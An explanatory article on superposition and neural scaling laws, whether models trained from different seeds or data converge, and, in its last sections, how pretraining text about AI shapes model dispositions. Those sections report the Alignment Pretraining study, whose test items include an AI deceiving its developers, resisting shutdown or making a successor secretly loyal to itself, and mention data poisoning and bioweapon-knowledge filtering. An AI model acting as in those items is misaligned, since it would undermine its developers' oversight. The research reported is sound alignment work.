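$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

To read them back, it uses a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It reads the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is present, $h$ is 1 and the readings are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is present, $h$ is −1 and the readings are correctly 0 and 1. The method fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both readings are 0.

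Suppose each feature is present in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the other. Both are present in one text in 10,000, and the average squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.0002. A model that stored the first feature perfectly and always predicted "absent" for the second would have an error of 0.01, 50 times larger. Sharing works well here because the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most texts. If each feature were present more than half the time, sharing would do worse than dropping one.

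The same trick puts three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no method of reading the model's vector could distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

### The toy model

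Researchers at Anthropic introduced a larger version of this set-up in 2022, as a toy model of what happens inside a language model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted it to find out how the loss depends on the length of the vectors. It works in four steps:

1. Each example is a list of $n$ feature values. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, and if it is present its strength $x_i$ is a random number between 0 and 2. Some features are much more common than others, and on average one is active at a time.
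2. The model compresses the list into a vector $h$ of only $m$ numbers. Every feature has a direction $W_i$, and the model adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength: $h = \sum_i x_i W_i$.
3. The model tries to recover each feature from the vector, using the same directions: $y_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot h + b_i)$. The bias $b_i$ is a constant learned in training.
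4. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the total squared error, $\sum_i (y_i - x_i)^2$.

The largest experiments used 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. The model represents a feature if the length of its direction is near one and ignores it if the length is near zero.

Liu and colleagues controlled how many features the model kept by changing its weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. The model kept few features with ordinary decay, but kept all of them when they replaced the decay with a term that pulled each feature's vector towards a length of one. This let them compare the two outcomes on the same data.

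### Weak and strong superposition

In weak superposition, the model keeps roughly the $m$ most frequent features, gives them directions nearly at right angles and ignores the rest. Nearly all its error comes from the ignored features. If it keeps the $k$ most frequent, the loss is:

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} p_i$$

The 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. How quickly the loss falls as the model grows therefore depends on how quickly the frequencies tail off. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1 and far more features than dimensions, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. When $\alpha$ is 1.2, doubling the vector length cuts the loss by only about 13 per cent. If the frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss doesn't follow a power law.

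In strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and their directions overlap. Suppose only feature $j$ is active, with strength 1. The output for another feature $i$ should be zero, but before the bias and ReLU are applied it is $W_i \cdot W_j$, the overlap between the two directions. The squared error is about the square of that overlap, so the loss depends on how small the overlaps can be.

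Geometry sets a limit on this. If $\nu$ vectors of length one share a space of $m$ dimensions, and there are more vectors than dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least:

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

For 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, $\kappa^2 = 49{,}000 / (1{,}000 \times 49{,}999)$, or about 0.00098. Shi and colleagues also give a minimum for the total squared overlap, and dividing it by the number of pairs shows that the average cannot be below $\kappa^2$ either. The table compares this minimum with the average for random directions.

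| Dimensions | Minimum squared overlap, 50,000 features | Average for random directions | Angle at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00098 | 0.00100 | 88.2° |
| 2,000 | 0.00048 | 0.00050 | 88.7° |
| 4,000 | 0.00023 | 0.00025 | 89.1° |
| 8,000 | 0.00011 | 0.00013 | 89.4° |

The average squared overlap between random directions is exactly $1/m$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of a unit vector's $m$ coordinates add up to one, so on average each is $1/m$. Each coordinate is the vector's overlap with one axis, and the average is the same for a random direction as for an axis. As the table shows, even a perfect arrangement improves on random directions by only 2 per cent at 1,000 dimensions and 8 per cent at 4,000. Training can therefore do little to lower the average below $1/m$, and a loss made up of squared overlaps should also fall roughly as $1/m$.

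In the toy model under strong superposition, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, $m$. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as $1/m^{\alpha_m}$ for three patterns of feature frequency. The exponent $\alpha_m$ was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The loss was also lower than in weak superposition with the same number of dimensions.

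The rule fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. Training then gives the common features well-separated directions and leaves the rare ones overlapping heavily. In these cases the loss fell faster than $1/m$, with an exponent of about $2(\alpha - 1)$ once $\alpha$ was above 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern but could not derive it from the toy model.

### The test on real models

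To check whether language models behave this way, Liu and colleagues examined models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature. The feature's direction was the vector that the model compares with its final activations to score that token.

No token had a direction of length zero, so all of the models were in strong superposition by this measure. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, in the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to $1/m$. The average squared overlap between token directions also fell roughly as $1/m$, though the researchers did not fit a line because the data were noisy.

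They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted one exponent to all the results, with a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The constants are needed because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to the predicted value of 1, though the margin does not include it.

The same idea could explain the Chinchilla scaling law. A model's number of weights $N$ grows roughly as the square of its width $m$ (the length of its vectors) times its number of layers. If developers increase width and depth in proportion, $N$ grows as $m^3$, so a loss proportional to $1/m$ is also proportional to $1/N^{1/3}$. The DeepMind team estimated the exponent for model size at 0.34, and the later refit gave 0.35.

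This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Other theories, which attribute scaling laws to the uneven frequency of skills in the data, could also predict an exponent of about a third if the frequencies followed the right distribution. In the four families, wider models also usually have more layers, so the fit cannot cleanly separate the effects of width and depth. Nobody has yet changed the interference in a language model while holding everything else fixed to see whether the loss changes as predicted.

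The toy model also leaves out most of what a language model does. It has no attention or feed-forward layers, and it only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token. Liu and colleagues argue that the next-token loss also grows with squared overlaps when these are small, but this is an approximation. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements cover only the model's last step, where it scores tokens, and not the earlier layers. Tokens are also the easiest features to count, and nobody knows how many other features a model has or how often each is active.

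Width may matter less for the largest models than for the ones tested. According to Liu and colleagues, developers seem to have grown models from 70 billion to 700 billion weights mainly by adding layers.

### What the 2026 follow-ups add

Two of the three researchers later fitted superposition into a larger formula. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the loss has three reducible parts:

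$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_1}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_2}{m} + \frac{c_3}{\ell}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, $m$ is the width, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The width term comes from superposition, and the depth term comes from layers that do similar work, so adding more layers averages out their errors. When a developer splits a fixed compute budget optimally, the three terms should be in the ratio 3:2:1. On this account, superposition causes about a third of the loss that more scale could remove.

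The formula fits the Chinchilla data well. It also fits the Pythia models, but Liu and Gore acknowledge that these cover too narrow a range of sizes to learn much about width and depth. They present the formula as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, a developer who changes the data or the architecture can change the coefficients $c$ but not the exponents. Better data would then improve every model in a series without changing how quickly performance improves with size.

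Findings on training speed are less consistent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a small network to imitate a fixed one on data with 1,024 features. Without superposition, the network learned the features one after another, starting with the most frequent. In one case its loss fell only as $1/t^{0.09}$, so training ten times as long would cut it by about 19 per cent. When the researchers compressed the features into 512 dimensions or fewer, common and rare features mixed and the network learned them all at once. The loss then fell roughly as $1/t$ in the middle of training, regardless of the feature frequencies, but later levelled off because the network was too narrow.

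The exponents measured in language models are far below 1. The Chinchilla fits put the exponent for training data between 0.28 and 0.37, close to the one third in the formula of Liu and Gore, who also co-wrote the toy study. They attribute the one third to the formula that turns scores into probabilities, which the toy network does not use. Chen and colleagues say that the exponent of 1 in their own results remains mostly unexplained. The toy result is better evidence that superposition spreads learning across many features at once than that it determines how fast a language model learns.

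The $1/m$ rule also doesn't specify how to divide a fixed number of weights between width and depth. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes of small model, in 12 sizes from 300,000 to 50 million weights. They measured each one's "gradient superposition", which reflects how strongly a model's output responds to small input changes and how much its responses to different changes overlap.

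At each of the five sizes from 10 million weights up, model shapes with less gradient superposition had a lower loss, with a correlation of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million weights, the correlation was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that a badly shaped model amplifies its own errors. They show mathematically that this happens in a much simpler kind of model, but have not shown that it is the cause in language models.

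In Liu and Gore's formula, the best ratio of width to depth stays the same as models grow, at about 64 to 1 for the Chinchilla models. A model with ten times as many weights should therefore be about 2.2 times as wide and 2.2 times as deep, whereas Sun and colleagues' experiments put the best shape at about 1.9 times as wide and 2.9 times as deep. The difference may matter little in practice, since Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5 per cent to the reducible loss. The two OLMo 3 models, at 128 and 80, are in that range.

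### Consequences for predicting and reading a model

In strong superposition, the loss follows much the same curve for many different patterns of feature frequency. A developer can therefore forecast the loss without knowing what the features are, but can learn little from the loss curve about what the model has stored. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in their ability to reason or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning.

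Low average interference also doesn't rule out rare failures. On most inputs, only a few features are active and they interfere very little, but an attacker can choose an input that activates many overlapping features, all pushing the same reading in the same direction. Shi and colleagues report that as superposition formed in the 2022 toy model, its vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled. In a later experiment with small classifiers, attacks stopped working once there were as many dimensions as classes. It remains unclear how far superposition explains the weaknesses of large models.

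Researchers once hoped to understand a network one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single position in the network's activations. That would work if each feature had its own neuron. But a model with 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions has 12.5 features per dimension, which is fewer than the 50 at a width of 1,000 but still too many for each feature to have its own neuron. Widening the activations to 50,000 dimensions would make enough room, but with the same number of layers the model would need about 156 times as many weights. Making models larger therefore makes features easier to separate in principle, but an observer who reads neurons one at a time still sees mixtures of features.

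A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, without superposition. In the heat and metal example, the two directions were at right angles and so did not interfere, yet both numbers in the vector depended on both features. Shi and colleagues also describe small networks that had enough room for every feature but still put several on one neuron because of their random starting weights. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained language model. Whatever the cause, reading one neuron at a time is misleading.

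Interpretations of individual neurons can also look more convincing than they are. Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. In a 2021 study that Shi and colleagues cite, Bolukbasi and colleagues did the same for randomly chosen directions and found coherent themes about as often as for real neurons.

Reading directions instead of neurons avoids some of these problems, but the reading method still matters. In the example with two features in one number, the ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare. A linear probe, which can only multiply and add, captures at most half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A poor score on a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a feature.

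The width a model needs also depends on how many features are active at once. For one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow almost with the square of that number. For a method that searches for the few features most likely to explain a vector, the width only has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of active features, provided the feature directions are suitably arranged.

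All these methods assume that the observer already knows the directions, as in a toy model. In a language model, the observer has to estimate them from the activations, as sparse autoencoders try to do. An estimate that reproduces the activations accurately can still be wrong, because different sets of directions can reproduce the same activations.

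## Whether the same recipe yields the same model

Suppose a developer trains three models of the same size with the same amount of compute. Models A and B get the same text but different random seeds, so any difference between them comes from chance. Model C gets different text of the same length. If scale alone determined the result, all three would match. If scale and data together determined it, A and B would match and C would differ.

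Whether two models match also depends on what the developer compares, because models can match in one way and differ in others. A and B might reach the same loss or get the same test scores. They might arrange texts the same way in activation space, so that two texts close together in A are also close together in B. Or they might contain the same individual features.

### Same scores, different answers

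Researchers have compared seeds systematically in small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues assembled fifty training runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and models of the same size differed only in their seed. The largest runs each used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700,000 of the estimate for Grok 4.

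Runs of the same size mostly finished with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, in which loss spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped during training. This happened in none of the 40 runs with smaller models. Ten runs are too few to show whether larger models are more prone to such failures.

The team looked for early warnings by sorting each run's checkpoints into five states, based on simple statistics of the weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two failing runs entered one of the states too early, long before their scores fell. But the method predicted final accuracy reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute.

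Runs with similar scores also often gave different answers. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that A and B choose the same answer on about 62 per cent of questions. They would differ on the rest even if their total scores were identical.

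The more accurate two models are, the less often they can disagree. If A and B each answer 95 per cent of the questions correctly, they must agree on at least 90 per cent of them. Kappa would still matter for questions near the limit of a model's ability.

### Same loss, different predictions

Two models can also have the same loss and still make different predictions. Suppose that after "the kettle began to", model A gives "whistle" a probability of 0.5, "boil" 0.3 and "leak" 0.2, while model B gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "whistle", both have a loss of 0.69. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their predictions are:

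$$\sum_j P_A(j)\ln\frac{P_A(j)}{P_B(j)} = 0.3\ln 3 - 0.2\ln 2 \approx 0.19$$

It is zero only if the two models give every word the same probability.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much predictions differed across five seeds at each PolyPythias size, using 4,662 tokens of held-out text. For the first 16 steps, all the models gave every token about the same probability. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions had become more alike. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use context, each in its own way, and their predictions moved apart even though the loss kept falling. After that, their predictions slowly became more alike again.

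The larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started. Models trained from different seeds agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended up differing more than they had before training, when none had learned anything. One of the two failing runs was among the five with 410 million weights, so the largest models may normally be more alike than these results suggest.

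### Measuring whether two arrangements match

Researchers would learn very little from comparing the activations of A and B number by number. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, heat was the direction (0.6, 0.8). Another seed might put heat at (1, 0) and metal at (0, 1), which is the same arrangement rotated. Researchers therefore compare the relationships between texts within each model.

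Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table for each model. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of the vectors for texts $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average vector. This number is large when the model represents the two texts similarly, and rotating the space doesn't change it. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

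A score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to scale.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each text's $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. It is the fraction of neighbours the models share, averaged over all texts. If the three nearest neighbours of "kettle" are "teapot", "saucepan" and "stove" in A but "teapot", "stove" and "whistle" in B, the overlap for "kettle" is two thirds.

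A high CKA score doesn't always mean that two models are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors, even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. For $n$ texts represented by random vectors with $d$ dimensions, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.8 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 texts. This happens because each text is always similar to itself, and with many dimensions these entries dominate both similarity tables. Real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors, so the effect on them is usually smaller.

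Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, and two 64-layer models give 4,096, so deeper models look more alike by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the items so that each one is compared with the wrong partner. They do this many times and find the score $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. They then rescale the real score $s$ so that $\tau$ becomes zero:

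$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.85 with $\tau$ at 0.80 becomes 0.25.

The evidence on whether models trained from different seeds arrange information in the same way is fairly good but mostly indirect. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and topics, from their models' activations, and got similar results for every seed. This shows that every run contains the information, but not that the runs arrange it identically. *Logic Before Language* (2026) tabulated how similar each layer of a model was to its other layers, and these tables correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. However, two models could have identical tables and still arrange texts differently.

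*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of a small model trained with four different random seeds. The overall shape was very similar across the runs, but a group of tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of them, and the researchers don't know why.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If large models came to represent things the same way whatever data they were trained on, model C would match A and B, and the choice of data would matter much less than scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for something close to this. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real objects.

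They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also work through an idealised case. Some training methods make the inner product of two items approximate their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

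$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

If kettles and steam each appear in 1 per cent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 per cent, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln 50$, about 3.9. If photographs and captions both recorded every scene completely, these frequencies would be the same in both, so an image model and a text model would learn the same inner products.

Real photographs and captions leave out a lot of information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech.

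Their main experiment used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models about which items were neighbours, but the highest overlap was 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

When Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with their correction, the result depended on the measure:

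| | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Score for unrelated random vectors (4,096 dimensions, 1,024 items, 10 neighbours) | about 0.80 | about 0.01 |
| Correlation with language ability, uncorrected | 0.86 | about 0.85 |
| Correlation with language ability, corrected | 0.45 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models come to agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

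Koepke, Zverev and colleagues think even this claims too much (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026). In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a sports car may be other vehicles because the collection contains nothing closer. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model could find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which tests agreement on broad categories.

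Scores held up much better between models trained on the same kind of data. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. One of the language pairs was two OpenLlama models of different sizes, so some of the shared arrangement remains when the scale changes as well as when the seed does.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newest models, those with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. On two easier language benchmarks, the link between higher scores and closer agreement partly continued.

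### Shared data or a shared world

Even the agreement on broad categories may come from shared training data rather than from the world itself. Developers train most large models on overlapping web data, and Koepke and colleagues would expect this much agreement from that overlap.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small models, including language models on Shakespeare or simple stories, and varied the fraction of training examples that each pair had in common. In nearly every setting, more overlap made the representations more alike. Giving the models more similar tasks also had this effect. In one experiment, two models saw identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but one learned to name the shape and the other the digit. Their representations became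 more alike as the researchers made their labels more similar. The paired models had the same design, so the effects of width and depth on CKA should not explain these results.

This shows that shared data can cause similarity, but not how much of the similarity between frontier models comes from shared data. Models may not need to share documents to be similar. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of face images developed similar representations. So model C might be nearly as similar to A as B is if its text came from different pages of the same web, but probably not if its text were all recipes.

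*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further, philosophical objection. It argues that a measure of similarity cannot establish what a representation is about. Two models might represent the word "kettle" similarly because both track kettles, or because both track the words that tend to appear near "kettle" on web pages, and the similarity scores would look the same in either case.

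### The same features

Individual features are the hardest to compare. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models, and these usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that shared neurons appear early in training, that over 80 per cent of them remain shared at later checkpoints, and that removing them makes predictions significantly worse.

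The 1 to 5 per cent figure probably understates how many features the models share. Models often spread a feature over many neurons, so two models trained from different seeds could both represent heat without having a heat neuron in common. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for shared directions instead, but the features found this way also vary with the autoencoder's own seed, so nobody has a reliable count of the features two runs share.

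*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which models learn the same procedures but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. It finds better support for the weak form. Induction heads are an example. All 30 of Howe's main models learned to copy repeated sequences, but at different training steps. A researcher who understands how copying works in one model can expect to find the same procedure in another, but will have to search for the heads that carry it out.

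### Which senses of "determine" survive

Scale and data largely determine a model's loss and average test scores, at least in small models and apart from occasional failed runs. Models trained on similar text also tend to organize what they represent in broadly similar ways and to learn some of the same procedures. The recipe does not determine which hard questions a model gets right, what it predicts for rare words or which neurons do what. A developer who has labeled a model's neurons would have to relabel most of them after retraining with a new seed.

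Scale alone determines much less. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, whether models of the same size learned to compare countries depended on how much text of the right kind they were trained on. The experiment on how pretraining text portrays AI systems also compares A with C, two models that differ mainly in their data.

The results for seeds may not carry over to frontier models. Predictions varied less between seeds in larger models, which suggests that chance matters less as models grow. But the only two failed runs were at the largest size tested, which was only 410 million weights. Ten 7-billion-weight models trained with different seeds exist, according to van der Wal and colleagues, but their intermediate checkpoints are not public.

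## How pretraining text shapes a model's dispositions

Much of the writing about AI on the web is unflattering. Films and novels feature computers that lie and kill, and researchers publish long discussions of how a future AI might deceive its makers. A language model processes this text in pretraining, and post-training then teaches it to answer as an AI assistant. If the model has learned from the web that AIs scheme, it may scheme when it takes on that role. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. An aligned AI acts as its developers intend, while a misaligned one works against them, for example by deceiving them or resisting being switched off.

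To test this idea, researchers have to change the training text about AI, retrain the model and see whether its tendencies change. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of this idea.

### Four models that read different things about AI

The team trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in their documents about AI:

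- The unfiltered model got the text as it was.
- The filtered model got the same text with most discussion of AI removed.
- Two more models got the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents (5.5 billion tokens). In one model's documents, AIs misbehaved in high-stakes situations. In the other's, they behaved well.

The filter discarded any document that named an AI company, mentioned a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or used a technical term such as "transformer", which presumably also removed some text about electrical equipment. It also discarded documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". In total it removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including a podcast transcript that was largely an advertisement for a networking course. The team replaced the discarded data with repeats of the remaining text.

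To measure dispositions, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on published writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The model answers with a letter, and small models often favour one letter whatever the question, so the team asked every question in eight formats, half of them with the options swapped.

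Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, which included news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. For each of 2,671 questions, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well and about 2,800 in which it chose badly. The other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, had no matching documents, so they test whether a tendency extends beyond the situations in the documents.

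| Model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Filtered | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

These are base models, which have no settled character. The prompt begins with a statement that the reader is an AI, and the model predicts which letter comes next. The score therefore measures which choice the model associates with an AI.

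Guessing would produce a score of 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect indifference or poor understanding more than a tendency to misbehave. The six-point gap between them is weak evidence that bad examples made the model worse, and on the held-out questions the bad examples made no difference. The fall to 9 per cent is far too large to explain by indifference or poor understanding, and it carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

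Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model had seen hardly any text about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and decides against it.

### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, modelled on that of OLMo 3 but without reinforcement learning. It used 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and 270,000 preference pairs. The team also trained versions that got synthetic documents only late, either in midtraining or in a short extra stage afterwards of a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The figures below are for the questions with matching documents. After post-training, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question)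 told each model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Documents added | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 45 per cent | 34 per cent |
| None (filtered) | 31 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67 per cent | 42 per cent |
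| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 74 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |

The model that got aligned documents throughout remained less likely to choose badly than the unfiltered one, at 9 per cent against 34. Much of the unfiltered model's improvement came from the wording of the system prompt. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the unfiltered model still chose badly 41 per cent of the time and the aligned one 12 per cent.

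The model that got misaligned documents throughout had the worst score of the four original models before post-training. Unexpectedly, it scored 21 per cent afterwards, well below the unfiltered model (lower is better). The same reversal appeared on the held-out questions, where it scored 15 per cent against the unfiltered model's 31, and under all four system prompts tested, so the wording of the test does not explain it.

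Tice and colleagues offer a possible reason. Earlier work on toxic text found that it can be easier to train an unwanted behaviour out of models that have had more exposure to it, perhaps because they represent it more distinctly. But the models that got misaligned documents late also had plenty of exposure, and they stayed at 42 and 43 per cent. The model's score had also begun to drop early in midtraining, while it was getting misaligned documents at an unchanged rate. The team checked its set-up for obvious errors and found none. With only one training run for each recipe, chance remains a possible explanation.

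### Why late documents had so much effect

Among the base models, documents had more effect the later they were added. Misaligned documents moved the score to 51 per cent when spread throughout training, 67 per cent when added in midtraining and 74 per cent when added after midtraining. Aligned documents moved it to 9, 6 and 1 per cent respectively. The two later methods used 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth as many as the method that spread documents throughout training.

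One likely reason is that less text follows a late document. After a model reads a document halfway through pretraining, it trains on about 250 billion more tokens, nearly all about other things, and each batch changes the same weights. Late documents also make up a larger share of the training text in the extra stage, where half the tokens are synthetic. Neither reason fully explains the result. Documents made up as small a share of the text in midtraining as in pretraining, and the scores settled early in midtraining, which suggests that much less text would have been enough. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation.

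After post-training, the advantage of late documents shrank. Using aligned documents only in midtraining gave between half and four fifths of the improvement from using them throughout, depending on the system prompt, and the short extra stage gave at least nine tenths. A developer can therefore take an existing base model, try several sets of documents and compare the results without repeating pretraining.

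The amount of text needed to shape a model's dispositions may not grow with the model's size. Research on training-data poisoning, cited by Tice and colleagues, suggests that a small, nearly constant number of documents can affect a model of any size.

### How much the scores mean

An assistant that picks the honest answer to a two-option question might still deceive a user over a long task, and models with 6.9 billion weights are too weak for a proper test of this. The same AI model wrote all the questions from similar kinds of source, so even the held-out questions resemble the situations in the synthetic documents. On a standard personality test, the four base models hardly differed in traits such as openness and agreeableness, which suggests that the documents had a narrow effect.

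Tice and colleagues also ran their questions on ordinary open models of about the same size. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned option 8 per cent of the time, OLMo 3 13 per cent and Meta's older Llama 2 19 per cent. These models differ from the experimental ones in many ways, and OLMo 3 was pretrained on far more text. The experiment shows that special documents about AI can change a disposition, but a developer can apparently get a score near 9 per cent without them.

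Average performance on seven capability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the model got aligned documents throughout, and to 47 per cent when it got them late. Most of the larger drop came from two tests, one of simple science questions and one of common sense about physical objects, where scores fell by 11 points each. The model with misaligned documents throughout did just as badly on the physical questions. The loss may therefore come from adding so much synthetic text, or from the changed order of the data, rather than from the documents' content about good behaviour. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds, so it is unknown how much the scores vary by chance.

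### Removing knowledge instead of adding examples

The unfiltered model in this experiment came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that aimed to build a model that anyone could download but that knew little about biological weapons. For safety, the project used harmless knowledge from nearby areas of biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

The team used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The flagged documents made up 8.4 per cent of the pretraining text. In one version, the team discarded all of them. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and cleared roughly half. The classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

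A model can score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also remained largely ignorant of the missing subject after heavy further training on it.

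But filtering changed what the models knew without making them less willing to help. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Anyone who can find the right paper can therefore supply the missing facts, although such a person may not need the model much.

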